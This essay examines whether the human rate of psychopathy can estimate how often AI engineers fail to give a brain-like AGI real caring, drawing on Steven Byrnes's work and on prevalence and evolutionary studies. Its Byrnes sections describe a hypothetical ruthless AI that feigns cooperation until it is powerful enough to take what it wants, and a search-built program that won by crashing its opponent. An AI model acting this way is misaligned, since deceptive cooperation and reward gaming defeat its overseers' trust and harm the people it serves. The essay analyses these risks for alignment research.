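# How evolution and AI engineers differ as installers of caring

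## Why the rate of psychopathy is used to judge engineers

Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and impulsive antisocial behaviour. People have these traits to different degrees, and only a small minority score high enough on clinical scales to count as psychopaths. Psychopathy is mostly a subject for psychologists and courts, but it also interests people who work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. It might help them understand the process that makes most people care about one another, and how often that process goes wrong.

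Caring here means being moved by another's welfare for its own sake. A person who acts kindly for a reward, or from fear of getting caught, does not care in this sense. An installer is whatever shapes a mind's motives, which is natural selection for humans and a development team for an AI system. An installer's error rate is the share of minds that lack the caring it should have produced. For engineers, the rate is sometimes the share of designs that lack it.

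Forecasters often start with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a group of comparable past cases, and adjust it for whatever is special about the case at hand. The human population is the one large group of past cases for installing caring in a generally intelligent mind, so its rate of psychopathy is an appealing starting number.

### The argument in steps

1. Natural selection left most humans with social drives, which are inborn reward signals that make other people's feelings and approval matter to a person.
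2. Some people appear to lack these drives, or to have very different ones.
3. So a recipe for caring that works in most cases still fails in some.
4. Engineers who want an AI system that cares could copy the human recipe, since nobody has seen another one work in a general intelligence.
5. So the engineers should expect failures too, and until they know more about their own methods, the human failure rate is a reasonable first guess at theirs.

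The argument's modest conclusion is that copying a recipe that works does not guarantee a caring mind every time. A handful of intelligent people without compassion would be enough to support it. The more ambitious conclusion uses the rate of psychopathy to estimate how often engineers would fail to produce a caring mind. For that estimate to hold, psychopaths have to be failures of the recipe rather than a variant that selection kept because it was advantageous. The engineers' process also has to resemble selection closely enough for the rate to carry over, at least roughly. The five steps don't show whether the engineers' failure rate should be higher or lower than the human one, and it could be very different in either direction.

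### Byrnes's proposal and the sociopath example

The idea of copying the recipe comes mainly from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience. He studies brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns by principles similar to those of the human brain. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he writes that the source code of such a system would have a slot for a reward function, which scores the system's behaviour and so shapes its goals. Programmers could put anything they liked in the slot. He expects the wrong code to produce a system with callous indifference to human welfare, and he says that nobody yet knows the right code.

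He has two main ideas for filling the slot and thinks people should pursue both. One is to work out how human social drives operate, edit them, and install the edited version. The other is to decide directly what the AGI should want and engineer toward that. A more recent post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), goes as far as discussing the implementation details of transplanting the social drives into AGI code.

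Byrnes would copy human social drives but leave out those behind spite, rage and the lust for power, if they can be separated from the rest. He doubts that neuroscientists will ever produce a complete blueprint of the circuitry, and suggests that a more realistic hope is to understand the fifth of it that accounts for most human social behaviour. He also doesn't think a good upbringing could replace the drives, and notes that when people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in affectionate homes, somebody has often been badly hurt.

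Byrnes argues that what people observe in humans would apply to an AGI that matched humans in every respect, but that an AGI will not match them. It will have only a partial copy of human drives, and it will not grow up with a human body in a human community. Its designers would therefore need a theory of how inborn drives and experience combine to produce moral motives, and no such theory exists. Byrnes makes this point about whether the AGI would turn out good, but it applies just as much to how often it would turn out bad. So the rate of psychopathy in humans is at most a starting point for estimating how often an AGI with an edited and incomplete copy of human drives would turn out bad.

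Byrnes brings up sociopaths earlier in his argument. (He uses "sociopath" and "psychopath" more or less interchangeably.) High-functioning sociopaths exist, so a brain can be generally intelligent without any inherent motivation toward compassion and friendship, and presumably an algorithm that works like a brain can be too. He also claims that the version without compassion is strictly easier to build, because somebody has to add compassion to the code. In a comment under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he points out that people with all sorts of social drives, including autistic people and extroverts, can also be intelligent and competent, so capability does not seem to depend on having one particular set of drives.

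Byrnes uses high-functioning sociopaths to support an existence claim, which would hold whether there were one such person in the world or a hundred million. He does not derive a failure rate for engineers from it. He also hedges the example, saying that high-functioning sociopaths probably do have some social instincts, only very different ones from other people's. The base-rate argument uses the same example but also relies on how common such people are. That number may well change depending on whether it counts people with different social instincts or people with none.

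In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes defines a ruthlessly sociopathic AI as one with no intrinsic concern for whether humans live or die. The FAQ is about systems that choose their actions by reinforcement learning (training by reward) or by searching through possible plans. A sociopathic system could still make mistakes, want several things at once, and behave very well for years. Byrnes compares the situation to choosing someone to live or work with. People try hard to find out whether a prospective partner's kindness is real, because circumstances change and the partner may one day benefit from betraying them.

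Some people doubt that the missing concern would matter so much. The FAQ considers the objection that laws and markets reward cooperation, so even a callous AI would find it worthwhile to behave. Byrnes agrees that this holds at first, but thinks it stops holding once AI systems are numerous and capable enough to take what they want. A commenter under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested that other agents would recognise the ruthless ones and refuse to deal with them. Byrnes replied that a smart ruthless agent would act cooperatively in that environment, unless others could read its mind. The two sides disagree about how long good behaviour lasts without caring behind it. They can still agree that behaviour and caring are separate things to count, and the error rate here is the rate of missing caring.

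### How selection and training shape motives

Natural selection shapes motives indirectly. Individuals carry different gene variants, some of which affect how the brain develops. If these variants lead individuals to behave in ways that help their genes spread, through their own offspring and those of their relatives, the variants become common over many generations. Biologists call this effect on the spread of one's genes inclusive fitness.

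Byrnes estimates that about 96% of the brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that it starts life producing useless output and improves with experience. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does useful work from birth, including sending reward signals to the learning part. Pain triggers negative signals, food triggers positive ones when one is hungry, and in most people the welfare and approval of others also trigger rewards. On this view, genes cannot write "care about your sister" directly into the brain, because the learning part has no concept of a sister until it has formed one. Genes can build the system that sends the rewards, and the learning part then comes to care about particular people through experience.

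Byrnes supports this partly by analogy with AI. MuZero, a program that learns to play games by reward, would make random moves forever if its programmers always set the reward to zero, and would never start pursuing justice on its own. He also cites research on rodents that has found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that orchestrate aggression, and others that orchestrate parenting. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, think genes install far more specialised mental machinery than he proposes. Byrnes also admits that he cannot yet fully explain human social drives in his own terms. The base-rate argument is probably compatible with either view, since both give genes a large part in producing caring.

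A person could lack ordinary caring because of unusual gene variants, differences in how their brain developed, or what happened to them afterwards. The rate of psychopathy includes all these cases, so it measures how often the whole process from genes to adult fails to produce caring, but gives little evidence about which stage failed.

Unlike evolution, engineers choose an architecture (the system's layout and learning rule) and the data the system learns from or the environment it practises in. They also write a reward function. During training, the system acts, the code scores the action, and the learning rule adjusts a very large number of internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system's motives result from these adjustments rather than being written in directly, so they depend on what the code actually scored and on how the system applies past lessons to new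 situations.

The result can surprise the people who wrote the code. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* retells how a graduate student set an automated search to produce a program that could win at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. The winning program requested moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default, which the code rewarded like any other win. No harm came of it, and the student could fix the problem and try again. Byrnes worries about the same thing happening with systems that carry out plans in the real world.

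Lined up side by side, the two processes look like this:

| | Humans | Brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|
| What settles the starting design | Selection among gene variants over many generations | Decisions by a development team |
| Where the rewards come from | Inborn signals, chiefly from the hypothalamus and brainstem | A reward function in the source code |
| What turns rewards into motives | Learning over a lifetime | Training, and any learning after release |

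The word "installer" applies to the top row. Each human life is in effect one complete trial of a reward function, and the results affected which reward functions reached the next generation. Byrnes calls this an outer-loop search. AI developers mostly cannot afford one, because a single large training run is already expensive and natural selection had many millions of trials. So they write the learning algorithm and the reward function by hand, and search automatically only over a few remaining settings.

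### What language models can and cannot show

There are no brain-like AGIs to examine, and language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, are imperfect evidence of how well engineers install caring. Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then adjust it with further training, some of it by reward. Byrnes argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that the abilities of these models still come mainly from imitation. If so, a chatbot may be considerate because it imitates text by people, most of whom had social drives, even though no engineer gave the model any.

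People disagree about how much that borrowed consideration is worth. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes one camp that takes it as grounds for hope, and another that considers it fake or brittle and expects it to break down as the models grow more powerful. Byrnes doesn't take a side, because he does not expect language models to become AGI. A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* disputed his picture of these models, objecting that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training. When a commenter asked whether Byrnes would change his mind if models stayed non-psychopathic even once reinforcement learning dominated, he replied that taking up most of the computing is very different from making the effects of the earlier imitation irrelevant. In another comment, a reader thought it more likely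 than not that developers could train a decent character into a model and keep it there through later training.

A second problem would remain even if the algorithms were alike. Tests of language models mostly measure whether a model follows a rule or an instruction sensibly. Byrnes gives the example of asking a coding assistant to make sure that a file has no memory leaks (a common programming fault). The assistant will usually not do this by deleting everything in the file. This common-sense obedience could come from something like concern for the user, from imitation of competent programmers, or from training that penalised the silly answer, and it is not possible to tell which from the behaviour alone.

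Byrnes concludes that one can't extrapolate from language models to brain-like AGI. He may be right about the systems' inner workings, but this seems too strict as a general rule. Much of what we learn from language models is about how often engineers' training produces the behaviour they wanted, and how often their checks catch it when it doesn't. Some of the engineers' habits and tools would presumably carry over to a new kind of system. Results from language models are therefore indirect evidence about the engineers as installers, and weak evidence about how often caring would be missing.

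A careful judge would first choose a human rate, which depends a good deal on who counts as lacking care, and then decide how much of that rate is error. The next step would be to adjust the result for engineers, who can aim at caring directly, while selection favoured only the spread of genes. Engineers can also inspect and test a system before they release it, select among designs, and correct them over time. The judge would have to weigh these advantages against evolution's very long track record and the fact that engineers can run one design as many copies, while every human is a separate individual. It makes sense to ask whether the engineers' error rate should be higher or lower than the human rate only after these adjustments.

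## Choosing the human failure rate to start from

Published estimates of how many ordinary adults are psychopaths range from zero to about one in five, depending on whom the researchers studied and how they decided who counted. A judge who wants a base rate has to decide which estimate to use first. Starting from 12% instead of 0.3% changes the answer by a factor of forty, which could easily outweigh any correction for the differences between evolution and engineers.

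### What the surveys found

Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) found 15 studies of adults outside prisons and clinics and statistically pooled their results in a meta-analysis, *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*. One study had two separate groups of participants, so there were 16 samples, with 11,497 people in all. They estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to 7.9%.

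The results behind this average varied widely between samples. Heterogeneity was 97.4%, which means that real differences between the studies, rather than chance, explain nearly all of the variation. The average therefore depends heavily on which studies had been done. Seven of the samples were of university students, three came from workplaces, and only six came from the wider community.

The measured rate of psychopathy seems to depend a good deal on the instrument. The best-established one is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare developed with prisoners. A rater interviews the person, consults their files, and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30 out of 40. A 12-item screening version, the PCL:SV, has a maximum score of 24, with cut-offs of 18 for psychopathy and 13 for possible or "subclinical" psychopathy.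 Studies that used either checklist gave a pooled rate of 1.2% (confidence interval 0% to 3.7%), compared with 5.4% for studies that used other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires.

The pooled rate also varied by type of sample, from 1.9% in community samples to 8.1% among students and 12.9% in organisations. When Sanz-García and colleagues put instrument and type of sample into one regression, type of sample remained statistically significant and instrument narrowly missed significance. With only 16 samples, it is hard to say how much of the difference in rates is due to each.

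Coid, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population*, used the screening checklist on 638 people aged 16 to 74 in households in England, Wales and Scotland. They put the prevalence at 0.6%, even at the lenient cut-off of 13.

In a 2014 study, Love and Holder gave a questionnaire to 427 Canadian university students. About 12% scored 3 or more on at least 8 of its 16 items about callous and manipulative attitudes, and Love and Holder counted those students as psychopathic. No rater interviewed the students or looked at how they had treated anyone.

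*Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) studied 203 American managers and professionals whose companies had picked them for development programmes. Eight of them (3.9%) scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, although 80% scored between 0 and 3. Babiak, who was working for the companies as a consultant, did all the scoring and reviewed some of it with Hare. Each manager accounts for about half a percentage point of the rate, so a few different judgements would have changed it noticeably.

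A newer study, *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022), makes the high figures look doubtful. It translated each of six definitions of psychopathy into ordinary personality traits such as altruism, modesty and self-discipline. A person usually counted as a clinical psychopath if about three quarters of the relevant traits were at least one standard deviation from the average in the psychopathic direction. Among 682 adults, the rate was between 0% and 1%, depending on the definition, with a mean of 0.55%. When the threshold was lowered to about 60% of the traits, the mean was 1.65% and the highest rate was 4.2%.

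The Spanish participants were friends and relatives of psychology students, so the sample was not random. Like the Canadian students, they described themselves on a questionnaire, but their rate was still low. This suggests that the high figures depend a lot on the rule for turning answers into a diagnosis, and that self-report alone does not produce them.

The Spanish team also averaged the three earlier community studies that had used the strict checklist cut-offs. They had found rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.9%, and the average, weighted by sample size, was 0.27%. One of the studies covered only men, which probably raised its rate, but it left out men with antisocial personality disorder, which probably lowered it.

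I would give the community samples the most weight for questions about evolution, because natural selection shaped the whole population, not just the people who get into management programmes.

Household surveys miss prisoners, who score much higher. Among the male prisoners used to set the PCL-R's norms, 15.7% reached the cut-off for psychopathy. But if one adult in 200 were in prison, including prisoners at that rate would raise the overall figure by only about 0.08 percentage points.

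### Where to draw the line

Sanz-García and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the evidence mostly supports treating psychopathy as an extreme of normal personality rather than a separate category. If so, no natural line separates psychopaths from everyone else, and the rate depends on where researchers set the cutoff.

In the cohort studied in *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, 4.2% met the usual PCL-R cut-off of 30 for psychopathy, and 15.2% met a cut-off of 25. The British household figure falls from 0.6% to 0.1% if the cut-off on the screening checklist rises from 13 to 18. Among the American managers, though, lowering the cut-off from 30 to 25 added only one person.

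Some cut-offs largely determine the rate of psychopathy a study finds. Fritzon and colleagues studied 261 purchasing and supply professionals in Australia and classified 21% as psychopathic, counting anyone who scored at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average on a psychopathy questionnaire. As Sanz-García and colleagues point out in the Spanish study, scores on such questionnaires follow a normal distribution, so this rule makes at least 6.7% of the population psychopathic by definition.

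That is a serious problem for anyone who wants an error rate. If everybody became twice as caring overnight and researchers recalculated the average, the same rule would still label 6.7% of people psychopaths. It identifies people who care less than others do, whereas an engineer wants to know how many people care too little by a fixed standard. The Spanish study has a milder version of this problem, since it also measures people against an average. Its rate isn't fixed in advance, because a person has to be unusual on many traits at once, but that requirement is also part of why the rate is low.

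The PCL-R comes closer to a fixed standard because raters compare each person with written criteria. But its cut-off of 30 is a convention, and nobody chose it to mark the point where caring disappears.

### What the checklist counts besides callousness

Only four of the PCL-R's 20 items deal mainly with missing feeling for others or missing conscience: lack of remorse, shallow emotions, callousness, and failure to accept responsibility. A person with the maximum on all four and nothing else would score 8, far below the cut-off of 30. The other 16 items are worth up to 32 points, so a person could in principle reach the cut-off without scoring on any of the four. Such people are probably rare, because the traits tend to go together, but the total is still only a loose measure of how much a person cares about others.

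The young violent offenders, for example, averaged 3.2 out of 8 on the four emotional items, compared with about 1 out of 8 for charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation. The group therefore showed a fair amount of callousness, even though few of its members scored 30 or more.

Criminal history makes the mismatch worse. The PCL-R has items for juvenile delinquency, breaking the conditions of release from prison, and committing many kinds of crime. A callous accountant with no police record scores nothing on these, while a car thief who is devoted to his friends might score on all three. Babiak and colleagues left out two of these items when they scored managers, because the items did not apply, and scaled up the score from the rest. *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* cites the manual of the screening version, which recommends that version outside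 prisons and courts because raters can complete it without criminal records. The screening version still has items for antisocial behaviour in youth and adulthood.

This could bias the base rate in either direction, because the checklist misses callous people who stay out of trouble and can count reckless offenders who care about some people. The Spanish study used ordinary personality traits instead of criminal records and still found a low rate, which is some evidence that the criminal items are not the main reason strict studies find so few psychopaths.

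### The dispute over the diagnosis

Some critics think the category of psychopathy is a mistake. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, author of *Psychopathy Unmasked*, argues that nearly every scientific claim about psychopaths has failed when researchers tested it. *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (Cooperman, 2026) reports his view that people with the diagnosis do as well as anyone else in empathy experiments, and that measurements of heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity do not support the idea that their emotions are shallow. Larsen makes a similar claim about their supposed lack of impulse control.

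Cooperman is not fully persuaded. She wonders whether the experiments are too simple to pick up a subtle difference, whether some people can mimic empathy, and how many real psychopaths would volunteer and answer candidly. She also notes an unpleasant implication: if Larsen is right, the people we call evil know exactly what their victims feel and still don't care.

Somebody can recognise fear in a face without being moved by it, so a person who lacks care could still get normal results on a recognition test. Normal emotional reactions to other people's distress would be harder to reconcile with a lack of care. If most people diagnosed with psychopathy have those reactions, the rate of psychopathy is a poor estimate of how often the installation of caring fails in humans, though it would not follow that everyone cares.

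Defenders reply that the traits form a real and recurring pattern. Babiak and colleagues found the same four groups of traits in the managers they studied as researchers had found in offenders, psychiatric patients and the general public. The four groups (interpersonal, emotional, lifestyle and antisocial) were strongly correlated. Defenders consider antisocial behaviour part of psychopathy itself, since lying and using people are antisocial even when they are legal. They say a psychopath has all four groups of traits at high levels, over a long time and in many situations, so being cold or manipulative isn't enough.

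Managers with higher scores also got much worse ratings as team players (a correlation of −0.71), although they got somewhat better ones for communication. The link may be partly circular, because Babiak had talked to the managers' bosses, peers and subordinates before scoring the managers, and people in the same positions supplied the ratings.

This is a reasonable defence of psychopathy as a description of certain people. It doesn't address Larsen's point about what happens inside them, and it makes the checklist less suitable for counting people who lack caring. If a psychopath must also be impulsive, irresponsible and antisocial, people who lack only caring fall outside the definition. An AI system without caring might be patient, reliable and law-abiding for years, and its closest human counterparts could be people these surveys leave out.

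### Which failure matters

The starting figure also depends on what the engineers are trying to avoid. On a narrow definition, a mind fails only if it cares about nobody, as Byrnes's ruthlessly sociopathic AI would. The closest human evidence is the strict community studies, which put the rate below 1%. Even some of the people they count may care about somebody, if Byrnes is right that sociopaths have unusual social instincts rather than none.

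A middle definition also includes people who have some concern for others, but too little to stop them from exploiting someone when they would benefit. No survey measures exactly this group, but rates of possible or subclinical psychopathy are a rough substitute. These are 0.6% in British households, 1.2% in an American community sample, and 1.65% on average in Spain. The pooled 4.5% from the meta-analysis is probably best treated as a high estimate for the same group.

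On a broad definition, a mind fails if its care does not reach everyone whom the engineers want it to reach. Many people who would score close to zero on the PCL-R fail this test. They love their families and are kind to their neighbours, but they give little thought to a famine on another continent, feel no grief when enemy soldiers die, and rarely worry about the animals they eat. (Why human concern is so limited, and whether that counts as a mistake by evolution, is a separate matter.)

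| A mind fails if | Human evidence | Starting figure |
|---|---|---|
| It cares about nobody | Community studies with strict cut-offs | Below 1%, perhaps 0.3% to 0.6% |
| It cares too little to refrain from exploiting people | Rates of subclinical psychopathy, and the pooled rate | Roughly 0.6% to 4.5% |
| Its care does not reach everyone it should | Ordinary indifference to strangers, enemies and animals | Far above 1%, with no measured value |

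The broad definition also has a cut-off problem. Most people would presumably prefer that a distant stranger lived, and many would give up a little to make sure of it. Most people pass if this weak preference is enough, but very few do if the engineers need a mind that would make large sacrifices for strangers or weigh their interests equally with those of its friends. Estimating the broad failure rate would mean choosing a point between these standards, and the prevalence studies don't help with that choice.

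Engineers might not need anything so demanding for a system with a small job and limited power. It might be enough for such a system to care about its users and respect everyone else's rights, just as most people are good enough neighbours without loving all of humanity. That is less reassuring for a system that affects millions of people, nearly all of whom would be strangers to it. Human concern is strongest for family and village, and an AI system has neither, so a faithful copy of the human pattern might leave most of us outside its concern.

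Psychopathy's rate of 1% suggests a recipe that usually works and occasionally goes wrong. Indifference to outsiders is a broader failure, common among people in whom the recipe has worked normally, so engineers who copied it faithfully should expect the same limit in most of their designs.

If the engineers only have to avoid building a mind that cares about nobody, the evidence supports lowering the starting estimate of their failure rate from the pooled 4.5% to below 1% of designs. This estimate is only moderately certain, because the samples are small and there are doubts about what the checklists measure. If the engineers have to build a mind that cares about everyone, the starting rate is far above 1%. It is almost certainly higher than under the narrow definition, because the broad definition of failure includes everyone who cares about nobody and adds many ordinary people, but the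 size of the increase is unknown.

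## How much of the human rate counts as evolution's error

Strict community surveys find that well under 1% of adults are psychopaths, but some researchers think psychopathy is an adaptation rather than a disorder. On their view, a few callous people among our ancestors did well by exploiting everyone else, so selection kept the trait. If they are right, the rate of psychopathy doesn't measure how often evolution makes errors in installing caring.

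### When selection favours caring

Helping usually costs the helper something, so a gene for helpfulness can spread only if enough of the benefit goes to other copies of the same gene. Relatives are the likeliest people to carry them. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out how close the relative has to be, and biologists now call the result Hamilton's rule. Selection favours an act of help when

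r × b > c

Here c is how many fewer surviving children the helper has as a result of helping, and b is how many more the recipient has. The relatedness r is the probability that the recipient inherited the same copy of a gene as the helper from a recent shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

Suppose that giving away food in a bad winter loses the helper one child, on average, and saves three of the recipient's. If the recipient is a sibling, r × b is 1.5, which is more than the one child lost, so genes for giving spread. If the recipient is a cousin, r × b is only 0.375, and those genes die out. The food would have to save more than eight of the cousin's children for them to spread. For a stranger, r is about zero, so no benefit is large enough for genes for giving to spread.

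Unrelated people can still gain by helping each other if they return favours. Suppose the recipient returns an equal favour with probability w. The helper loses c now and can expect to gain w × b later, so helping benefits the helper on average when w × b is greater than c. With the numbers above, w must be greater than one in three.

Our ancestors probably met that condition with most of the people they knew. Ene, Wong and Salali (2022), in *Is it good to be bad?*, point out that humans hunted and gathered for most of their history. Hunter-gatherers who don't store food live in camps of 30 to 40 people, share meat because no hunter can count on making a kill, and ostracise people who don't cooperate. Nearly everyone in such a camp is a relative or someone who will be around to return a favour, unlike a passing stranger.

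Genes that made people care about family and neighbours, but not much about anyone else, would have spread in these conditions. Indifference to distant strangers is therefore roughly what one would expect if evolution had worked, rather than a malfunction.

Hamilton's rule is about helping behaviour, though, and not about the motive behind it. A gene that produced real concern for a brother would spread as fast as one that produced shrewd calculation about him, if both led to the same behaviour. Real concern may have been easier to evolve, since a calculating brother has to work out the return on every favour. But someone who treats relatives well without feeling anything for them has not failed by the standard of fitness, which makes some of the evidence below harder to interpret.

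### Why psychopathy might persist

Psychopathy runs in families to some extent and makes people worse relatives and neighbours, so one would expect selection to have removed it by now. Researchers have explained its survival in at least three ways.

In *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995), Linda Mealey argued that a predisposition to sociopathy varies across the whole population in a bell curve, and that selection has kept a small, fixed percentage of people in a niche for exploiters. The niche depends on frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait is advantageous when rare and loses its advantage as it becomes common. A lone cheat does well among trusting people, but as cheats multiply, people learn to spot them and the cheats waste more time on each other. Ene and colleagues give the example of bluegill sunfish. Most males invest in growth and reproduction and become large, while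 some stay small and mate by sneaking in.

A simple formula shows how this could produce a steady minority. Let p be the exploiters' share of the population, and let their fitness advantage over everyone else be a − k × p. The number a is the advantage that the very first exploiter enjoys, and k measures how fast the advantage shrinks as exploiters become more common. If p is below a/k, exploiters leave more children than other people and their share grows. If p is above a/k, they leave fewer and it shrinks. So it settles at a/k. With a = 0.02 and k = 2, that is 1%. (These numbers are illustrative, and so are the ones for mutations below. Nobody has measured them.)

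Colman and Wilson (1997), in *Antisocial personality disorder*, built a model of this kind from the game of Chicken, also called Hawk-Dove. They wanted to explain why antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that overlaps with psychopathy, is about equally common in very different societies, however much those societies spend on fighting antisocial behaviour. They concluded that if the mechanism is social rather than biological, removing antisocial people only opens places for others, and the population returns to its equilibrium. An equilibrium share would therefore differ from an ordinary error rate, which stays down after somebody repairs the faulty items.

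The textbook two-person version of Hawk-Dove shows how strong the formula's assumptions have to be. Two people want a prize worth V. A hawk who meets a dove takes it all, two doves get an average of V/2 each, and two hawks fight and get an average of (V − C)/2 each, where C is the harm from losing. If hawks are a share p of the population, a hawk does better than a dove by V/2 − p × C/2. This has the same form, a − k × p, and the share of hawks settles at V/C. To keep it down to 1%, the harm from losing a fight has to be a hundred times the value of the prize, because hawks that rare hardly ever meet each other. That seems a lot, unless most prizes are small and many fights are deadly. Otherwise, something else would have to hold exploiters down, most obviously their neighbours' vigilance.

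The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that evolutionary game theory can explain stable mixtures of cooperators and cheaters, but that the results depend on the assumptions. One important assumption is who does the exploiting. The formula sets the share of exploitative behaviour, and that share can be 1% if one person in a hundred always exploits others, or if everyone does so one time in a hundred, in which case nobody is a psychopath.

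Ene and colleagues point out a related problem, which is that the sunfish come in separate types, whereas psychopathic traits shade gradually into normal personality. They add that researchers have found little evidence of inborn cheater types in highly social species. Wim Crusio, in *The sociopathy of sociobiology* (1995), called Mealey's evolutionary reasoning logically flawed and thought she had read too much into the genetic evidence. In *The sociobiology of sociopathy* (2004), he argued that at least one other hypothesis explains her data equally well.

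Copying errors in DNA produce new harmful variants every generation, and selection takes several generations to remove each one. The level of harmful variants at which these two processes cancel out is called mutation-selection balance.

Suppose one copy of a faulty gene is enough to prevent ordinary caring. The fault arises in one in 100,000 copies of the gene per generation, and people who have it leave 10% fewer children. Selection then removes a tenth of the faulty copies each generation, while mutation adds new ones equal to 0.00001 of all copies. If q is the faulty share of all copies, the two balance when 0.1 × q = 0.00001, so q is 0.0001. Everyone has two copies, so about 0.02% of people are affected. It would take about 50 such genes to affect 1% of people.

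On these numbers, most people with a fault inherited it. New mutations in the 50 genes would affect only 0.1% of births, and the other 0.9% would come from faults that arose in earlier generations and that selection hadn't yet removed. So even here, the share of uncaring people is ten times the share born with a new mutation. That ratio depends on how much the fault reduces the number of children its carriers have. If carriers had only 1% fewer children, each faulty gene would affect 0.2% of people, and five genes would be enough to reach the same 1% total.

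Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2012), in *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy*, think that psychopathy almost certainly involves many genes, each with several variants. Treating caring as fifty separate genetic switches is therefore unrealistic. In a more plausible version of the mutation story, many slightly harmful variants circulate in the population, and psychopaths are the people who inherited an unlucky combination. The principle is the same, but a rate is much harder to calculate from this version.

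The third explanation gives more weight to upbringing, especially a harsh childhood. According to the Adaptive Calibration Model, which Ene and colleagues describe, a child's body adjusts its stress response to the conditions it meets. A dangerous home triggers the response repeatedly. This changes which genes are active, which changes hormone levels, and some children end up with a stress system that barely reacts. They become unemotional and are not much bothered by danger or other people's disapproval. This protects them from chronic stress and makes it easier to take risks and compete, which may have been the best available strategy for someone likely to die young. Genes still affect which children respond this way. Mealey similarly distinguished primary psychopaths, who are callous because of their genes, from secondary ones, who become callous when circumstances make it advantageous.

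The explanations lead to different expectations:

| If psychopathy is | Psychopaths should have | Their violence should | Their early brain development should look |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strategy for rare exploiters | As many surviving children as other people | Mostly spare relatives | Normal |
| The result of harmful mutations | Fewer surviving children | Possibly hit relatives more often | Probably disturbed |
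| A response to a harsh childhood | More than caring people from equally harsh homes | Mostly spare relatives | Normal |

The mutation row is the vaguest, because a mutation might knock out one social drive and leave the rest of the brain untouched.

### What the tests have found

Counting psychopaths' children should be the best way to test the two explanations. If psychopaths are exploiters whose share of the population has settled at equilibrium, they leave as many descendants as everyone else. If mutations cause psychopathy, psychopaths must leave fewer, because otherwise selection couldn't remove the mutations.

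Studies conflict on whether people with more psychopathic traits have more children. In Ene and colleagues' review, some studies found that they had more, one found that they had fewer, and others found that only the interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulativeness, went with having more. The samples mixed men with women, and people who had finished having children with people who had not. Most researchers had measured things like promiscuity instead of counting children. Evidence on survival is less mixed. People with high psychopathy scores, especially on the reckless and antisocial traits, tend to have worse health and die earlier, and so do their children.

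A convincing count of psychopaths' children would need a very large study. If people have two children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and psychopaths have 10% fewer, researchers would need about 440 psychopaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a prevalence of 0.5%, they would have to screen nearly 90,000 adults to find that many. The prevalence surveys in the 2021 meta-analysis covered fewer than 12,000 combined.

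Even a perfect count today would describe the wrong environment, because modern psychopaths have access to contraception and anonymous cities, and many spend years in prison. Ene and colleagues expect psychopathic traits to reduce fitness among hunter-gatherers, who know each other well and ostracise antisocial people, but when they wrote, no one had measured psychopathy in a small-scale society. Their expectation, if correct, would count against the exploiter theory, because the strategy would have had to evolve in such societies.

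Krupp and colleagues tried a less direct test based on Hamilton's rule, which applies to harm as well as help. Suppose a theft gains the thief one child and loses the victim three. Selection should favor it if the victim is a cousin or a stranger, but not if he is the thief's brother, because a brother's loss counts for half, and half of three is more than one. Selection should therefore have produced exploiters who spare close relatives. But serious mental illness tends to go with more violence toward relatives, so if psychopathy is an illness, we might expect psychopaths to attack their families more often than other violent men do.

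Krupp and colleagues reviewed 400 case files of violent men whom a Canadian mental health centre had evaluated, and 289 were complete enough to use. Raters had scored each man on the PCL-R from his file, and 109 scored 25 or more. The victim was a parent, child or full sibling in 32 cases, a more distant relative in 9, and an unrelated person, such as a friend, a wife or a stranger, in 248. Men with higher scores tended to have attacked victims less closely related to them. The association was weak but statistically significant (p < 0.001), and it held when the researchers left out sexual assaults, which people might avoid committing against relatives for other reasons.

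A simpler explanation is that psychopaths attack their relatives less because they see less of them. Psychopathic offenders were less likely to have been living with family. When Krupp and colleagues removed the 49 men who had been living with family, the association became weaker and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). With only 41 relatives among the victims to begin with, the data couldn't support much more analysis.

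The comparison group is also a problem. Some of the men with low scores had schizophrenia or another serious disorder, which can lead people to attack their families, so the psychopaths might look restrained only by comparison. Krupp and colleagues reply that if psychopathy were a disorder too, all the psychopaths would be disordered and should have been at least as likely to attack relatives. That would follow if every disorder weakened the inhibition against hurting relatives, but a disorder could remove compassion without weakening this inhibition.

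Krupp and colleagues also admit that psychopaths commit violence that gains them nothing and often brings severe punishment. Such violence is strange for a selfish strategist, and they suggest that it may be spite, which can evolve if it hurts people who carry rival genes. The suggestion may be right, but a theory that can explain both profitable and pointless violence is hard to refute. They don't claim to have proved that psychopathy is an adaptation. Their results count against the idea that psychopaths are indiscriminately broken people, but don't show that psychopaths care about the relatives they spare.

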